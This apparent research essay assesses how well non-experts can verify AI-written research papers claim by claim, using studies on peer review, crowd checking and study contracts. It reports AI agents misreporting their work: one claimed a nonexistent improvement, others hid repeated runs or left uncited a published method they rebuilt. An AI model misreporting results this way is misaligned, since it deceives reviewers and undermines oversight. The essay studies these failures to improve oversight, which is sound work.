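In Owen and Bye's October 2026 test, the agents that had to invent a better training method were less honest about their failures. Owen and Bye compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans that the agents had never seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

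Neither model came close. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all, but its write-up claimed an improvement. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain the poor result. A splitter might turn Fable 5's claim into "the new technique improves performance", which a checker could work through in three steps.

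The checker would start with the score, which would pass. Fable 5 had searched its reruns for a good score, so a saved version of the model probably did reach the reported figure.

The next step is the method. The write-up describes the technique in detail, and if the code contains the same technique, that passes too.

The last step is to check whether the technique caused the improvement, and the claim fails here. Two runs of the same method can give quite different scores. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Ren (2026) compared methods for improving AI agents' prompts, skills and memories. The typical gap between two methods was a few percentage points, which was less than the difference between two runs of the same method. So the checker should count how many times the agent ran the new technique and the baseline. If the agent compared the best of twelve runs of the technique with a single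 run of the baseline, the comparison is unfair, and the improvement may be due to luck alone.

The overstatement is *caught with artifacts*, but only if the checker gets the full list of runs and knows to count them. Given only the winning run and its log, most non-experts would mark the claim as supported.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the permitted part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. A non-expert could find the training times in the logs but might not realise that they matter.

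The write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. Both models barely mentioned existing work, although their reasoning showed they had built on it. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. A non-expert could find this in minutes by searching the transcript for the names of published methods, so this flaw is *caught with artifacts*.

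GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. In the repeat run on the detector question, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. In Epoch's test, it left the repeated runs out of its write-up. The difference may be due to the task, since Epoch asked for a better score than a strong baseline, while the detector question called for a paper. There are too few runs to tell. A checker should read the logs even if the same model's last report was honest.

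## How well non-experts check single claims

The verdicts so far are based on the assumption that a checker who gets the right claim and readable evidence will notice the flaw. None of the evaluations of AI scientist systems tested whether non-experts do. The closest evidence comes from studies of other readers or other material, and each differs from a claim-by-claim review in ways that could overstate or understate how well non-experts would do.

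The most important difference between reading a whole paper and checking a single claim is that the reader has to search for mistakes without knowing where they are or whether there are any. People, including experts, are very bad at this. A checker with one claim and its evidence only has to judge whether the two agree.

### Experts with a whole manuscript

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers report. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, describe a trial with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average, reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and so missed at least two thirds of them.

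Baxt and colleagues found much the same in a trial published in 1998. Their reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% missed that the results didn't support the conclusions. In a claim-by-claim review, a reviewer would get each conclusion separately and have to answer whether the results support it.

Reviewers may notice more errors than they write down, since someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight. But this can't explain all of the misses, because the reviewers who didn't reject the BMJ papers found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, meaning that the researchers hadn't assigned patients to treatments fairly by chance. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

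Training made little difference to how well reviewers found errors. Schroter and colleagues trained one group of reviewers face to face and gave another a self-taught package, and neither group did much better than the untrained one. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. A short course would probably not help non-experts much more than it helped these reviewers, at least if they had to search whole papers.

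### Contradictions in plain sight

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 people in seven countries to look for discrepancies, meaning two statements that can't both be true, in the tables and figures of one published heart study. This task is simpler than recognising a biased randomisation, which takes training. Half of the readers were medical students, and only 37% of the whole group had published any research.

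The article had 39 known discrepancies. In one, a table lists 18.1% of a group of 200 patients as having a certain condition, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. In another, patients' oxygen uptake falls from 1,546 to 1,539 millilitres per minute, but the table gives the change as −29.3 instead of −7.

Readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. 82% missed even the discrepancy that was found most often. The more experienced readers, those who weren't medical students, did only slightly better, and more than half of them found at most one discrepancy.

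Nearly everyone missed that −29.3 is wrong, though checking it takes only subtraction. This result is uncomfortable because a mistake of this kind would count as *caught from the paper alone*.

However, many of the readers weren't looking for discrepancies. When Cole and colleagues asked them afterwards what they had been doing, many said they had been comparing the two groups of patients or thinking about what the results meant. Only 30% described checking both of the first two tables for discrepancies. The typical reader who recorded a time spent 20 minutes on the whole task. A checker who got the claim "oxygen uptake changed by −29.3", with the two measurements next to it, would mostly just have to subtract. Cole and colleagues didn't test that, but it's hard to believe that 95% of people would get it wrong.

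Together, the study's 260 readers found two discrepancies that Cole and colleagues had missed during their own long analysis. But none of the readers noticed that the article implied a patient had an impossible negative score on a heart failure scale. No table states that score. A reader has to work it out from other figures, so a splitter who listed only the stated claims would leave it out too.

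### Researchers with an AI-written paper

The study with the most similar material used researchers as checkers. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system, developed mainly at Stanford University, that saves a record of every step it takes. The system comes with an "audit agent", a language model that answers questions about the code and the saved record.

To test the audit agent, Queen and colleagues planted errors in a paper on predicting how mutations affect proteins, written from one of the system's runs. Language models proposed 75 errors, and the team kept 36 after removing duplicates, easy ones and those that would be almost impossible to find in the time available. Eight machine learning researchers then had an hour each to review the paper. Four, chosen at random, got the paper and the code and weren't allowed to use AI. The other four also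 got the saved record and the audit agent.

| | Paper and code only | With the record and the audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four researchers without help found one planted error between them. According to the paper's abstract, scientists with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors, but that ratio compares 14 errors with one, in a study of eight people. If the unaided group had found one or two more errors, the ratio would have fallen to a half or a third of that. The direction of the result is believable, but we shouldn't rely on its size.

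It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the audit agent, because the second group had both the agent and the saved record, and Queen and colleagues didn't test a group with only the record. We can't calculate a false alarm rate either, because the reported problems that didn't match a planted error may have been reviewers' mistakes or real flaws in the original paper.

The team removed the easy errors, which were mostly large, obvious changes to the text that a non-expert would have had the best chance of catching. So we learn little from the study about simple mismatches. It does show that access to the code isn't enough. These researchers could read code far better than a non-expert, but an hour with all of it barely helped them when they had no particular claim to check.

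The audit agent was sometimes wrong. In one session, it reported a statistical inconsistency because it had confused two quantities. It withdrew the complaint when the participant objected and pointed to a figure in the paper. A non-expert might well have accepted the complaint. But other reports were useful and easy to confirm. In another session, a participant asked the agent to check the methods, and it found that the numerical precision stated in the paper differed from that in the code.

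### The same material as a list of claims

Queen and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a claim-by-claim review, but with language models as the reviewers. They took 50 claims from the final report of a DiscoveryAgent project on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make them false. An auditor model then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

With the saved record, the best auditor (GPT-5.6 Sol) got an average F1 score of 0.965, where 1 means that it caught every false claim and flagged no true ones. With only the report, it scored 0.268. People given a whole paper and a record found a tenth of the errors, while a model given a list of claims and a record found nearly all of the false claims. This gap can't be attributed to the list alone, because the two tests used different papers and different errors, a language model doesn't get tired, and half of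 the claims on the list were false, far more than a checker would normally see.

How a system organises its record also affected the auditors' performance. They did worse on projects by two other systems, and the weaker models' performance fell the most. In one case, a figure in the report had been raised from 44.3% to 58.7%. The dataset summary didn't contain the true value but pointed to another file that did, and only three of six auditors caught the change. If this carries over to people, non-experts would benefit even more than experts from being shown the right line of the log.

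Claims with something removed were harder to check. One falsified report had its warning removed that the system had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission. The evidence was in the record but spread over several experiments.

### Code in small pieces

The best evidence on splitting work among ordinary people comes from software. Adriano and van der Hoek (2016), in *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and eight real bugs from open-source programs. Each bug was inside a single Java method (a named block of code) of 7 to 78 lines.

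A program turned the eight methods into 129 small questions, 25 of which covered faulty lines. A typical question was whether the condition in lines 273 to 275 had an issue that might be related to the failure. Twenty workers answered each question, and Adriano and van der Hoek tried several ways of combining the answers.

| Rule for flagging a question | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Bugs located |
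|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers match or outnumber no answers. | 52% (13 of 25) | 6% (6 of 104) | 7 of 8 |
| About five of the 20 workers answer yes. | 76% (19 of 25) | 16% (17 of 104) | 8 of 8 |
| The question is in the top two for its method by yes answers. | 60% (15 of 25) | 4% (4 of 104) | 8 of 8 |

These rates look slightly better than they should, because Adriano and van der Hoek chose the cut-offs after seeing which ones located the bugs with the fewest false alarms. They disclose this.

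For 12 of the 25 questions about faulty lines, more workers answered no than yes, so a single worker picked at random would probably have missed the fault. The second rule found more faults because workers who answered yes were often right even when they were outvoted. A review that gives each claim to one person will therefore miss many faults, and one that decides by majority vote may not do much better.

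Most of these workers were probably better programmers than a non-expert checker would be. They had to answer at least three of five questions correctly on a programming test. Only 648 of 1,698 people passed, and they reported an average of 7.8 years of programming experience. Like the bachelor's student who ran the first AI Scientist, they had relevant skills but were not researchers in the field.

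Unlike anyone checking a paper, they also knew that the code was broken and could see the failed test and the error message. A bug in an AI scientist's code often produces a normal-looking number. But diagnosing a bug is harder than most checks in a claim-by-claim review. It is most like checking a method claim against code, and is much harder than comparing a number with a log.

Two of the harder bugs to locate were conditions that a programmer had left out. Every question was about existing code, so none could address the missing condition directly. Adriano and van der Hoek had to count the line where the failure showed up as the faulty one. A claim-by-claim review has the same trouble with omissions, because it covers only the claims a paper makes.

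Small questions didn't make the surrounding code easier to understand. A larger share of workers quit because the task was too difficult when the method was longer, even though each question was about only a few lines. The correlation was strong, but with eight methods it is only suggestive. A short claim may therefore not be easy to check. For example, a checker needs to understand the whole network to judge the claim "The penalty applies to the hidden states."

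Checking this way is also slow. Workers took an average of 367 seconds per answer, or about 263 hours for 211 lines of code. At that speed, one checker would need 12 hours for a paper with 120 claims, and 20 checkers per claim would need about 245 hours in total. Many claims would take less time, but a reviewer would still have to reserve large groups of checkers for the claims that the main result depends on. Checking already uses up some of the time that AI saves. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK, in which 46% of those for whom AI frees up time spent over a quarter of that time checking its output.

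### Questions that name the possible fault

Someone checking a single claim still has to think of what might be wrong with it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checking gets easier when someone else has already suggested a specific error. It used language models as checkers and mathematics as the material, so the result may not carry over to human checkers or to claims about experiments.

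On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging single proposed errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nie and colleagues then designed a procedure that uses this difference. One step is to search for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it, and the other is to judge whether each one is real and serious enough to matter. On average, this left experts with 46% fewer wrong solutions to review than taking several votes on the whole solution, at the same low rate of wrongly rejected good solutions.

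The full solution is always available during the search step, even when the search focuses on one part. This precaution also makes sense for papers, because a checker who sees only one sentence can't notice that it contradicts another section.

Software could suggest possible errors and leave non-experts to judge them. In the PairBlend example, a reviewer could be told that the log of the final run gives 81.9% and asked whether this is the run that the paper describes. That is a much narrower question than whether the reported accuracy of 84.1% is correct, and a wrong suggestion would waste only a few minutes. However, people may not look for errors that the software doesn't suggest, and non-experts may agree too readily with a confident suggestion. Even with logs and code, the language-model checker that Luo and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects, so people would have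 to reject many of its suggestions.

Specific questions seem to help people as well. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test of an online tool based on CONSORT, a standard list of what a clinical trial report should contain. Trained early-career researchers used the tool to review about 120 trial reports. They detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual review process had.

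That result is an encouraging sign that non-experts can catch omissions. A report can be inadequate without containing a false sentence if it leaves out something readers need, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups. The early-career researchers could catch such omissions because the tool included questions about them. A similar list for AI scientist papers could include questions about how many runs the system made and how it chose the one it reported.

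Reminding people of a list is less useful. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on reporting checklists probably had little or no effect on how complete the reports were. The two results measure different things, but a likely explanation is that an email is easier to ignore than a blank answer on a form. The early-career researchers also had research training, so non-experts would need questions in plainer language.

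### Guesses from plausibility

People can also judge a claim by whether it sounds right. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict, for each of 27 well-known findings, whether other researchers had got the same result when they repeated the study.

Non-experts in the study by Hoogeveen and colleagues predicted replication correctly 59% of the time, slightly better than chance. When they were also told how strong the original evidence was, their accuracy rose to 67%. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) built statistical models that predicted replication with about 70% accuracy, similar to groups of scientists betting on the outcomes. The two papers didn't cover all the same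 studies, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that non-experts with a summary of the evidence can get fairly close to experts on this task, but that the task is hard for everyone.

The 59% probably doesn't carry over to machine learning papers. Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that counterintuitive findings were the least likely to replicate. Everyone has experience of how people behave, so a strange claim about behaviour stands out, but most people have no intuition about whether a penalty on a network's hidden states should improve its arithmetic. Invented claims in AI-written papers also tend to sound ordinary, such as a claim that results were averaged over three runs when the system made only one.

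The improvement from 59% to 67% is more relevant. It came from telling people plainly how strong the evidence was, without any training. A checker who knows that the new method was run twelve times and the baseline only once is in a similar position, if someone has explained why that matters. But the people in this study were predicting an outcome, and getting two thirds right would be a poor result for someone checking a number against a log.

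### Detection rates and false alarms for a whole paper

A non-expert who sees a reported number next to the right line of the log would probably catch most mismatches, though "most" is a guess. The closest figure comes from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, whose two annotators agreed on 45 of 48 numbers. Those annotators were also authors on the study, and they could have agreed on a wrong label.

The crowd's 52% to 76% is the best guide to how well non-experts check method claims that require reading code, though a single non-expert would probably do worse. If no claim points to the problem and checkers have to find it themselves, the rate could easily fall to the few per cent that Cole and colleagues found.

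False alarms add up across a paper's claims. Suppose the main result depends on ten claims, all of them correct, and the paper goes to an expert if checkers flag any of the ten. At the crowd's false alarm rate of 6% per question, about 45% of sound papers would go to an expert. Under the rule that caught 76% of the faulty lines, 83% would. These figures assume false alarms on different claims are independent, and simple numerical claims should produce fewer false alarms. But a review tuned to miss very few flaws could send nearly every paper to an expert.

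One remedy is to require a checker who flags a claim to copy out the evidence against it, so that someone else can judge that objection alone. Nie and colleagues' results suggest that judging the objection is easier than judging the original claim. For example, a second person could confirm in a minute that the log shows 320 passes through the data instead of 400. A vague objection, such as that the method seems weak, wouldn't stop the paper unless an expert agreed with it.

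Anyone who runs such a review can also measure these rates by planting errors, as the medical journals did. Queen and colleagues' list of alterations would be a good start, since it includes changed numbers, exaggerated effects, misdescribed methods and removed caveats. The altered claims should be rare, because people who know that half the claims are false will check more suspiciously than they would in ordinary work. The sound claims matter as much as the altered ones, because they are needed to measure the false alarm rate.

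## Which flaws the checks catch and which they miss

The table compares sixteen flaws from the seven evaluations. The verdicts are judgements, made on the assumption that the checker gets the evidence in the third column.

| Flaw | Evaluation | Evidence needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saving of one second in 116 passes for energy efficiency. | Beel and colleagues | The results table | Caught from the paper alone |
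| The text says attention gives no improvement, but the chart shows 100%. | Yamada and colleagues | The chart | Caught from the paper alone |
| A few failed signals become proof that none can work. | Kirgis and colleagues | The list of signals tested | Caught from the paper alone |
| The paper describes several settings, but the code tests one. | Beel and colleagues | The code | Caught with artifacts |
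| Test examples also appear in the training data. | Yamada and colleagues | Both sets of data | Caught with artifacts |
| The system quietly uses a smaller or invented dataset. | Luo and colleagues | The code that loads the data, and the number of test examples | Caught with artifacts |
| The scores come from a random number generator. | Zhang and colleagues | The program that wrote the result file | Caught with artifacts |
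| The method relies on a language model that the code never calls. | Meng and colleagues | The code | Caught with artifacts |
| References don't exist. | Meng and colleagues | Academic databases | Caught with a literature search |
| A published method appears under a new name. | Gupta and Pruthi | The earlier paper | Caught with a literature search if plain words find the source, otherwise only with expert knowledge |
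| The penalty acts on the wrong layer of the network. | Yamada and colleagues | The code, and what researchers mean by "hidden state" | Caught only with expert knowledge |
| The experiments are too small. | Zhang and colleagues | What the field expects | Caught only with expert knowledge |
| The agent picked its five traits by hand. | Kirgis and colleagues | What a fair choice of traits would be | Caught only with expert knowledge |
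| The reported score is the best of several on the test set. | Luo and colleagues | A list of all runs and their scores | Missed because no claim states the flaw |
| The baselines are out of date. | Zhang and colleagues | The paper's literature review, next to its results table | Missed because no claim states the flaw |
| The research has no clear purpose. | Kirgis and colleagues | An expert's opinion | Missed because no claim states the flaw |

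These flaws are a selection, so the number of rows with each verdict doesn't show how often the checks would catch flaws in general. The verdict depends largely on the type of claim.

Citation claims and numerical claims are the easiest to check, because the checker compares them with a record. Method claims vary in difficulty. Anyone who can search a file can check whether a program calls a language model, but seeing that a penalty is in the wrong place takes some knowledge of neural networks. Checkers can easily fault a conclusion that is worded too strongly for the evidence next to it, but they will find nothing wrong with a modestly worded conclusion from a weak study.

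The flaws that non-experts can catch are serious ones. A paper is worthless if its scores come from a random number generator or if its model was trained on the test data. A claim-by-claim review with access to the full files would have stopped several of these papers before anyone had to judge whether the research was well designed.

### The 2024 system and the mid-2026 agents

The first AI Scientist, from 2024, mostly made crude errors. It left placeholders in its manuscripts, invented numbers and cited a median of five references per paper. The two papers by Claude Opus 4.8 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had 16 and 36 references, while the human-written papers on the same questions had 52 and 69. The Claude agents reported their results faithfully but designed the research badly.

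The agents reported their work honestly, although seven of the eleven collaborators whom the team asked before the runs had expected them to cherry-pick results or keep trying analyses until one looked significant. One expert reviewer still thought that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The reviewer could be right even if the reporting was honest, because an agent can change its hypotheses after seeing early results and then report accurately what it did.

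This contrast between evaluations doesn't establish that AI scientist systems in general have moved from crude errors to bad design. Each manuscript from the first AI Scientist cost about $6, whereas the 2026 agents each had $3,000 and six days. Beel and colleagues were testing whether the system worked at all, while the 2026 reviewers were judging papers by the standards of a leading conference. The 2026 study also included only two papers.

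Differences between agents at a single date can be just as large. When Zhang and colleagues gave three coding agents the same topics and instructions, the share of papers that didn't match their files ranged from 5% to 77%. Lee and colleagues later found integrity violations in most of the papers by nine agents, some newer than Opus 4.8. To measure a trend, someone would have to give the same tasks to successive systems and review the results the same way each time.

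If systems do come to report their work more accurately, a claim-by-claim review will find fewer flaws, and a clean result will be weaker evidence of a paper's quality. The remaining flaws will mostly be those in the last six rows of the table.

### Forty claims and one error

Even for flaws that non-experts can catch, the review's outcome depends on how often checkers are right and how their answers are combined. Suppose a paper has 40 claims, one of them false, and a checker flags a false claim 80% of the time and wrongly flags a true one 5% of the time. These rates are made up but plausible for someone comparing numbers with a log.

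With one checker per claim, the 39 true claims produce 39 × 0.05 = 1.95 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁹, or 86%. Each paper gets an average of 2.75 flags, of which only 0.8 are right.

If three people check every claim independently and the majority decides, all three flag the false claim 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two flag it 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time. The majority therefore catches it about 90% of the time. By the same calculation, the majority wrongly flags a true claim 0.7% of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm in the paper falls to about 25%.

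| Rule | Chance of catching the false claim | Average number of false alarms | Chance of at least one false alarm | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker decides. | 80% | 1.95 | 86% | 40 |
| Two of three checkers must flag the claim. | 90% | 0.28 | 25% | 120 |
| One flag from three checkers is enough. | 99% | 5.6 | Over 99% | 120 |
| A second checker must confirm each flag. | 64% | 0.1 | 9% | About 43 |

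Sending a paper to an expert after a single flag makes sense when checkers answer one question about the whole paper, such as whether a solution breaks the task rules. With 40 claims and three checkers, nearly every paper would go to an expert. Asking a second person to confirm each flag takes by far the least work of any way to reduce false alarms, but more than a third of the errors would be missed if that person is no better than the first. Fewer would be missed if judging a specific objection is easier than judging a claim from scratch, as it was for language models in the tests by Nie and colleagues.

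The gain from voting depends on the checkers making different mistakes. Suppose three quarters of all flaws are plain, and each checker finds 95% of them. The rest take some background knowledge, and each checker finds 35% of those. Each checker still finds 80% of all flaws on average. A majority of three would find 99% of the plain flaws but only 28% of the harder ones, for a total of about 81.5%. Voting then adds 1.5 percentage points instead of ten, and the majority is less likely than a single checker to find the harder flaws. This case is plausible, since the majority missed nearly half of the faulty lines in the crowd experiment on code.

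Checkers can also share false alarms. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, one solution by The AI Scientist-v2 scored 26.26 with tuned settings. The code used those settings only on computers configured in a certain way, and the auditors' computer wasn't, so they got 22.34. Three non-experts who re-ran the code on the auditors' computer would all have flagged the score, and a vote would have made this doubtful objection seem more certain.

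To keep checkers independent, Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose having checkers write down a first judgement before they see anyone else's. They also propose giving less weight to agreement between people who share a lab, a language model or code. This stops checkers from copying each other, but it can't help if none of them knows what a hidden state is. Choosing people with different backgrounds, such as a programmer and someone who has taken a statistics course, would be better for that.

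All of this assumes the false claim is on the list. In the FactReview study, software listed 88% of a paper's claims and graduate students listed 68%. If false claims are as likely to be listed as true ones, three checkers would catch 79% of them with the software's list and 61% with the students'. If the flaw is an omission, no number of checkers would catch it.

### True claims in a misleading paper

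A paper can mislead even if every claim on the list is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test made of true statements rearranged into deceptive stories. FactScore, a program that splits a text into single facts and checks each one, scored 50.45 on the test, about what it would have got by guessing. The best existing program scored 64.23.

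Something similar could easily happen in a research paper. Suppose an agent raises the learning rate and accuracy improves by three points. It then adds a new component, and accuracy stays the same. In the paper, it writes that it added the component and adjusted the learning rate, and that accuracy improved by three points. Each statement matches the log, but most readers will credit the component. A checker would notice only if the splitter had written out the implied claim that the component improved accuracy, or if the checker could see the log entries in order.

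A claim-by-claim review can also miss errors caused by ambiguous names. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) reports that language models can write paragraphs in which each fact is verifiable but the whole is false, because the facts are about different things with the same name. In a machine learning paper, "our method" could mean the most accurate version in one sentence and the fastest version in the next. The review would pass both claims, even if no single version is both the most accurate and the fastest.

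Splitting a text into claims can also introduce errors. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases in which software judged a text correctly as a whole but wrongly after splitting it. Some of the resulting lists of claims had lost background details or the links between statements, such as one thing causing another. Others contained vague references like "this event", repeated a point several times or changed its meaning.

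Splitting claims into pieces helped a weak checking program slightly but hurt a stronger one. On claims from Wikipedia, the weak program's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 56.9% when it got the pieces instead of the whole claim, while the stronger program's fell from 80.0% to 71.1%. (Accuracy here is the average of the rates for true and false texts.) According to Hu and colleagues, small pieces are easier to judge, but each one adds a chance of error, and for a strong checker the added errors outweigh the benefit.

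Non-experts presumably resemble the weak program, which is mildly encouraging. But these checkers were all software, and the texts they checked weren't research papers. Hu and colleagues mention one earlier project with human checkers, QABriefs, which split claims into questions and used those questions to write short briefs. Crowdworkers checked facts more accurately with the briefs.

Each small claim also needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compares giving claim-checking software separate evidence for each piece of a claim with giving it the same evidence for every piece. Splitting the claim helped only when the evidence was separate, and otherwise could make the results worse. This suggests that a non-expert given 40 claims and one large folder of logs may find them no easier to check than the original paper.

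Two precautions would help against misleading combinations. The splitter could treat each "so" or "because" as a separate claim, with the comparison that supports it as evidence. At the end, one person should read the abstract alongside all the verdicts and ask whether it would lead a reader to believe something that nobody checked.

### Who writes the list of claims

So far, we have assumed that a sensible person splits the paper into claims and keeps the right wording. Software already lists explicit claims more completely than graduate students do, so listing them probably doesn't take an expert. But different programs make different mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that FactScore, which aims for the smallest possible facts, often breaks a text into too many pieces. VeriScore, which keeps only facts that someone could verify, tends to leave out context.

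On longer answers written by ChatGPT, VeriScore's lists had about five claims each, and a checking program that used them was 67.3% accurate. FactScore's lists had nearly nine, and accuracy fell to 57.9%, lower than when the answers weren't split into claims (65.3%). Accuracy recovered to 67.0% after a language model corrected errors in FactScore's lists. So it's worth having someone review the list before the checking starts, and a non-expert could find many of these errors, such as repeated claims or an unclear "they".

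It's harder to list what a paper should contain but doesn't. PaperBench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research, illustrates what this takes. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, agents try to reproduce 20 papers from a 2024 conference, and rubrics break each task into smaller and smaller requirements. PaperBench's developers wrote the rubrics with each paper's authors, who know which steps a result depends on, including steps that get only half a sentence in the paper. They can add requirements that splitting the text into claims would miss.

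AI-written papers have no such author. The system that wrote the paper could also write the rubric, but it would probably leave out whatever it had overlooked. Claude Fable 5 made this mistake when it checked its experiments against its own incomplete list. A human expert could write a rubric for each paper, but that might take almost as long as an ordinary review.

Experts would spend less time if they wrote one set of questions for each type of study, like the CONSORT checklist for clinical trials. Software would add questions about each paper's claims, and non-experts would answer them all. This would catch many omissions that are common in a field, but not those unique to one study.

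### Fixing the plan in advance

An omission is easier to find if there is a record of what the paper was supposed to contain. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose such a record, which they call a study contract. Before the agent runs the experiments, a person approves a fixed description of the research question, data, methods to compare and measures of success. The contract also lists every expected run, the evidence each claim will need and the changes the agent can make without asking.

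The contract's list of runs is the most useful part for a non-expert. For example, the contract may list 24 runs while the agent reports results for only 20. If those 20 are consistent with each other, a reader who had only the paper would see nothing wrong. A checker with the list can count the runs and ask what happened to the other four. Repeated attempts count toward the same run, so a run that succeeded on the fifth try can't be reported as succeeding on the first.

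Waks and Glocker also explain why even the most skilled reviewer needs this record. Two studies can leave behind identical folders that lack a certain test, even though the approved plan required the test in one study and made it optional in the other. A reviewer who sees only the folder must give both studies the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

Eighteen language models reviewed eight small study packages, each in a sound version and a version with a planted fault, without seeing the contracts. Six of the faults left a contradiction or an obvious gap in the package, such as unequal training budgets or an overly broad claim, and 16 to 18 of the models noticed each one. Two models noticed that the description of how the data were split was missing, and one noticed that a required result file was missing. Only one of the 144 reviews of sound packages raised a false alarm.

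The low figures for missing items are partly due to the models' instructions, which were to abstain if they couldn't decide and not to treat absence of evidence as evidence of a defect. A simple program that had the contract caught all eight faults without a false alarm, but it also had a rule written for each fault, so the comparison isn't fair. Waks and Glocker acknowledge this, and also that they made up the faults themselves. Nobody has yet compared reviewers with and without a contract on equal terms, or tried it with people.

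A contract would change the verdicts on some of the flaws in the table. If it requires the agent to choose its method on validation data and use the test set once, choosing by test score breaks a written rule, and a non-expert can check for that in the log. If it lists the baselines, a missing one is easy to notice. Without a contract, audits can excuse omissions. Meng and colleagues, for example, treat details missing from a method section as acceptable simplification and count only fundamentally different algorithms as mismatches.

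A fixed plan could prevent research from adapting to what it finds, so Waks and Glocker would fix only the rules for changing the plan. The contract could allow an agent to stop a failing experiment early, as long as the run stays on the list. For any change outside the rules, the agent would have to get a new approval or present the result as exploratory.

Who can grant exceptions also matters. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* told its agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but let a helper agent waive the rule if it considered the exploration sufficient. Both agents settled on an approach long before the 48 hours were up. Under a study contract, only a person could approve an exception, and the agent couldn't edit the contract or the logs.

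The coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested also planned their experiments in advance, but nobody had approved those plans, so an agent could have passed easily by planning very little. Waks and Glocker expect the same problem with contracts, since giving an agent credit for keeping its promises creates an incentive to propose trivial studies.

### An expert for design and importance

A study contract doesn't ensure that the plan is good. If the agent in the persona study had promised to test five hand-picked traits and then tested them, it would have passed every check. Someone who knows the field has to read the plan, preferably before the agent spends its budget, while it's still easy to choose better traits.

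Software isn't ready to judge whether a research plan is sound. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,099 research plans from conference submissions, removed the results and asked 12 language models whether each plan was sound. On average, the models approved 74% of the plans that reviewers had rated as weak. When told to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the weak plans but also rejected 64% of the sound ones.

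The reviewers had read the complete papers, so they may have marked some plans down for problems that appeared only in the results. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 65% of the plans the researchers considered unsound. The most balanced models did better than the average. GPT-5.4, for example, rejected 65% of the weak plans and accepted 75% of the sound ones. Newer models may have improved further. Nobody has tested non-experts on these plans, but non-experts would have less knowledge of the field to draw on than the models.

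Zong and Zhang point out that a paper can be correct but unimportant, and they want reviews to record separately what a paper claims, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the work is useful to anyone. They also rank checks by depth. Someone who has looked up one citation or compared one figure can say "I checked this component", and a full audit of the method counts as a deeper check. On this scale, reviewers who find 40 claims supported have checked 40 components but haven't done a full audit, and the summary of a claim-by-claim review shouldn't suggest that they have.

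The expert would then have two fairly short jobs. Before the experiments, they would approve the plan. Afterward, they would read the flags and what remains of the conclusions, and decide whether the result matters. How much time this saves depends on how many flags are wrong, since an expert who gets two false alarms with every paper may soon stop reading the flags.

### What the makers of these systems release

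Catching nearly half of the flaws in the table requires either artifacts or a literature search, so how many a review catches depends heavily on what the systems' makers release. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 research systems and found the following:

| What the makers release or disclose | Systems (of 24) | What a non-expert could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) | Whether the program does what the paper describes |
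| Prompts | 17 (71%) | What the system's instructions were |
| How the system selected its results | 16 (67%) | Whether the paper follows the stated rule, if there are logs |
| Random seeds or run traces | 9 (38%) | Which run produced a number, and how many runs there were |
| A method for checking novelty | 9 (38%) | How the system searched for earlier work |

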